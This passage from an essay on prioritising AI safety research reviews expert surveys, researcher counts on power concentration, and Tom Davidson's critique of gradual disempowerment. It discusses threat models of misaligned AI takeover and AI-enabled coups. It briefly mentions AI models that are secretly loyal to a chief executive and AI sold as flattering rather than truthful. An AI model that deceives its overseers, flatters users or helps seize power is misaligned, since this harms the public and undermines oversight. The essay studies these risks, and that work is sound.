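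If the memos did change minds, they changed the minds of leaders, most of whom had thought about these risks for years. That is weak evidence about whether stories steer newcomers. The memos were also arguments rather than vivid risk narratives, and they emphasized a threat that *AI 2027* plays down. Still, leaders choose mentors and advise funders, so a change in their views could affect newcomers within a year or two.

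### Earlier surveys

Researchers disagreed about the threats well before *AI 2027*. In 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 135 AI safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 replied. The survey, published in 2021, compared several routes to existential catastrophe, including takeover by a superintelligence, the slow and sudden failures described in Paul Christiano's 2019 essay, war and deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates.

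*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Takeover by a misaligned AI was the most common account of how a catastrophe might happen. Seven experts accepted it to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight may not have discussed it, because the interviews didn't cover every topic.

Several people described something else entirely:

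- Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%, and the chance of extreme inequality becoming permanent at around 5%.
- Gillian Hadfield feared that people would stop trusting banks, courts and other institutions once these relied on AI systems that don't reliably follow social and legal rules.
- Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running an economy that no longer needs people, and leaving humans something like a wildlife preserve in Australia.

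Filan described a scenario close to gradual disempowerment before the paper of that name existed. McLean found more opposition to the standard takeover story than expected, though the sample was small and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of misaligned AI. The field's experts seem to have worried about a wider range of threats than a newcomer would guess from its best-known stories.

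One interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, also credited those stories of AI takeover with inspiring a kind of safety test that standards would otherwise have left out. So a story may help a field by suggesting methods as well as by drawing people in.

The earlier researchers were mostly judging which catastrophe was most likely, while the leaders in the 2026 survey were judging where more resources should go. Comparing the two sets of results therefore doesn't show that experts have shifted their concern from misaligned takeover to human takeover. A person can consistently think that misaligned takeover is the greatest danger and that the next grant should go to preventing coups.

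*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the largest survey of working alignment researchers, which was about methods. Nearly all of the roughly 125 respondents came through a post on LessWrong. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and least enthusiastic about theory. They generally did not think that alignment research was on track to succeed, or that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

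Berg and colleagues suspect that people favour evaluations and interpretability because these offer tangible, measurable and prestigious progress in the short term, and that the field has settled on a "local optimum". This explanation closely resembles John Wentworth's streetlight argument. The survey doesn't test it because respondents didn't explain their rankings. All three work at AE Studio, a company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, so they had a professional interest in finding that the field needed more such approaches.

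Respondents accurately predicted how their peers would rank the methods but misjudged when their peers expected AGI. Most did not expect it within five years, yet they thought most other researchers did. The survey took place a year before *AI 2027* came out, so that story can't have caused the misperception, although it could have reinforced it.

Someone who started the survey but gave up argued that its sample was probably unrepresentative. In their view, the survey was long, many questions seemed uninteresting, and few people had heard of AE Studio, so those who finished were probably more junior and less involved in the field than the label "alignment researchers" suggests. The survey team replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and they came from organizations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

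The reply shows that many respondents were real researchers, but not that they were senior. A company makes the list if a single employee took part. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. A fairly junior sample is less of a problem here, because its views may be closer to newcomers' views than those of a summit of leaders would be.

None of these surveys reports juniors' and seniors' priorities separately. Berg and colleagues published their anonymized data, including how long people had been involved, so anyone could compare how the two groups ranked methods. For threats, the simplest approach would be to ask a cohort of new fellows the questions from the 2026 leaders' survey on their first day. If the fellows scored misaligned takeover much higher than the leaders did, stories could explain the gap, but so could leaders' greater knowledge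 of which work already has enough people.

### How few people work on power concentration?

A researcher who works on AI and power concentration estimated in 2026 that perhaps a dozen people worked on it full-time. The researcher thinks most people agree that the problem is serious, but many don't know what to do about it. Suggested projects include requiring several people to authorize an AI system's most consequential actions, and building models that obey the law even when their operators want otherwise.

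The 2025 staff count supports a number of that size. It lists eight people at Forethought, not all of whom work on this subject, and two at Formation Research, which studies how a bad political order could become permanent. A dozen people out of 1,100 is about 1.1% of the field. Even someone who thought human takeover deserved only 5% of the effort would get a neglect ratio of 1.1 ÷ 5, or about 0.22.

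But this count leaves out anyone whose work helps prevent coups but isn't about them. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on AI-enabled coups, has pointed out how similar the two takeover threats are, and some tools could help with both.

The result depends heavily on how we count such work. Suppose 5% of the other 1,088 people do work that protects against human takeover as well as a specialist's would. That adds about 54 people to the dozen, for a total of 66, or 6% of the field. The neglect ratio then rises from 0.22 to 1.2, and the threat no longer looks neglected.

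I don't expect shared tools to cover the whole problem, though. An audit can catch a model that is secretly loyal to a chief executive, but it can't stop a president who openly orders loyal systems and has the legal authority to do so.

### Is gradual disempowerment a separate threat?

Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment should count as a major threat in its own right. In rough notes on the paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, he argues that the most convincing versions of the threat either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over the rest. He considers the economy, culture and the state, assuming in each case that AI systems do what people want.

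If people stopped earning wages, some would still own companies, land and computers. If AI systems didn't own property, all income would go to human owners. Even if the systems earned something, governments could tax it. Most people could end up poor and powerless, but humanity as a whole would still control the wealth.

AI may produce nearly everything people read and watch. People with money would still decide what to pay for, and those who chose harmful products would visibly do worse than those who didn't. Davidson admits that this argument isn't decisive.

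He largely accepts that governments could stop serving citizens whose work they no longer need, but he doubts that the people in charge would lose power too. A few dozen people would control the leading countries and AI companies, and each could ask a truthful superintelligent adviser what was about to happen. He can't see why such a small group would compete so fiercely that all of its members lost power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

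He also argues that by the time a coup or an AI takeover becomes obvious, it may be too late to stop, so the work has to be done beforehand. A gradual process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, with help from better AI.

Davidson then makes the best case he can for the other side, and finds it stronger than he expected. In his version, AI systems don't seek power, but they serve people imperfectly. Companies sell flattering AI because customers prefer it to truthful AI. People adopt ideologies that justify handing over more control, and treat warnings as attacks on their status. Hundreds of officials and executives are too divided to coordinate. He considers this a coherent and distinctive threat, though less worrying than the two kinds of takeover.

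Much of the disagreement is about whether to sort threats by outcome or by cause. A world in which a few owners hold all the power has a similar outcome to a human takeover, but it could arise without anyone plotting or breaking the law. Davidson calls the slow loss of citizens' economic value an importantly different route to concentrated power from a coup. Sorting by cause seems more useful for someone choosing a research problem, since a test for secret loyalties would not help people whose labour had lost its value.

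The way we sort threats also changes which ones look neglected. In the invented field of 100 researchers, gradual disempowerment has a ratio of actual to deserved researchers of 0.2. If we merge it with misaligned takeover, the combined threat has 62 researchers and deserves 60, a ratio of 1.03, so it no longer looks neglected. If we merge it with human takeover, the combined threat has 7 researchers and deserves 30, a ratio of 0.23. So even if Davidson's argument succeeds completely, it supports more work on power concentration.

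The argument for waiting is weaker for gradual disempowerment than for technical problems that better AI could help solve. Kulveit and co-authors describe pressures that reinforce one another, so a society that waits for clear evidence may have less power to act by the time that evidence arrives. Tax systems and democratic institutions also take years to change.

### When low effort is right

A threat can deserve few researchers even if it is very dangerous, because extra people may achieve little. We can show this with a simple model in which each additional researcher on a threat helps less than the one before:

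benefit of one more researcher ≈ danger × tractability ÷ number already working on it

Tractability here means how much progress a given amount of work produces. Researchers are best allocated when adding one more would bring the same benefit for every threat, because otherwise moving someone to a different threat would help. The number of researchers on each threat should then be proportional to its danger multiplied by its tractability.

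If two threats are equally dangerous but one is ten times harder to make progress on, the ideal split is 10 to 1, or about 91% of researchers on the easier threat and 9% on the harder one. Respondents who thought only about danger would say that each deserves 50%. The harder threat would then have a neglect ratio of 9 ÷ 50, or 0.18, even though the allocation was already ideal. A survey has to make clear that "deserves" includes tractability, or every difficult problem will look neglected.

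This may partly explain why there is so little work on gradual disempowerment. Even Kulveit and co-authors say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for addressing it. But a problem can also look intractable because hardly anyone has tried it. Forethought's paper described secret loyalties as a route to a coup, and within about a year they had become a subject for experiments, once a few people had worked out what to build and test. When a dangerous problem has no obvious first step, it may be sensible to pay a small group to look for one, and to add more people if they succeed.

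People outside AI safety may already be working on threats that look neglected within the field. One respondent to the 2026 survey wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies were likely to handle it, whereas the same agencies might cause an authoritarian takeover. Counts of AI safety staff also don't include economists who study automation or political scientists who study coups, though some of their research is clearly relevant.

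A low ratio also isn't enough to determine which project a particular newcomer should choose. A good machine-learning engineer with little interest in politics might contribute more to the hundredth project on deceptive models than to the third on tax policy. An economist should probably choose the tax policy project.
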